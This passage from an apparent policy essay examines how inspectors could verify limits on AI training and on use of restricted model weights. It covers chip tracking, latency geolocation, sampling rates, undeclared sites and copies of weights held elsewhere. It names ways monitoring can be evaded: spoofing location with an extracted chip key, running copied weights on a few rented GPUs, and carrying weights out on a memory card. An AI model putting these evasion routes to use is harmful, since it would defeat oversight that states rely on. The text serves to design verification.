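All these checks require the verifier to know where the chips are. MIRI describes inspectors who visit data centres to count chips, look for tampering and set up cameras, and expects this could start almost immediately once states agreed. Finding chips that the operator never declared is harder. One approach is to record each chip when it leaves the factory and track it from owner to owner, which is feasible because few companies can make the most advanced chips.

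A chip could also help prove its location by answering signals from several servers. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 200 kilometres of the server. MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the chip's private key and have another device answer in its place. Even a genuine reply shows only where the chip is, not what it is running.

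*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* calculates that inspectors in a country with 100,000 chips would need to take about 3,000 chip samples a year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run the size of PaLM, Google's 2022 model, within 30 days of its end. This assumes that the chips regularly save snapshots of the weights they are training. The calculation suggests that an organisation about the size of the International Atomic Energy Agency could monitor for runs of 10^25 operations or more.

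Unlogged inference is much harder to find this way, because it needs fewer chips. If eight of the 100,000 chips were running the restricted weights, inspectors would have to check about 25,000 chips at random for a 90% chance of including at least one of the eight.

Use at undeclared sites is even harder to find. Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal hidden data centres by their heat, but a machine with eight GPUs uses only about ten kilowatts and could run in an ordinary office building. A verifier would depend mostly on purchase records, intelligence services or whistleblowers to find it.

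### Copies of the weights held elsewhere

Suppose an employee of the hypothetical operator copied the restricted weights before the agreement began and now runs them on a rented server abroad. The taps, memory challenges and power meters at the declared cluster would show no violation. Chip tracking would show only that the rented server is where its owner says it is. The cloud company might check its customer's identity, but an order for eight GPUs is too ordinary to stand out.

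A search cannot show that no such copy exists, so the verifier needs evidence that nobody could have made one. There are two ways to get this evidence.

One way to rule out unlogged use is to show that the decryption key has gone only to attested enclaves since training. The developer would have to train the model inside enclaves and encrypt every intermediate version it saved, and the hardware would have to resist attack throughout. A single failure would permanently invalidate the evidence. Confidential mode still performs poorly when training is spread over many machines, as it is in large runs, so the developers of today's largest models probably cannot meet this condition.

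A commercial licence is a more favourable case. If the owner trained the model and gave the operator only encrypted weights, readable copies on the owner's premises don't matter. The owner only needs to know whether the operator ever got the key, and the owner's key service records every release. That record is good evidence if the operator cannot forge an attestation, which again favours machines hosted by someone other than the operator.

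The other way is physical custody. From the end of training, the weights would have to stay in a few places where guards accepted by both sides control the doors and cables. A limit on outgoing traffic would prevent theft over the network, but two terabytes of weights fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail, so the guards would have to search people and account for every disk. MIRI's hope that states could monitor every copy of a model depends on a similar condition. If the model already existed when the guards arrived, they could secure only the copies the operator showed them.

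If neither condition holds, the verifier has to rely on people. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues caution that their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. One person can copy a file and tell no one, but selling answers from it involves more people, including customers, any of whom might report it.

An agreement could avoid the problem by covering only models whose developers kept them under one of these conditions from the first day of training. Existing models would then need some other rule.
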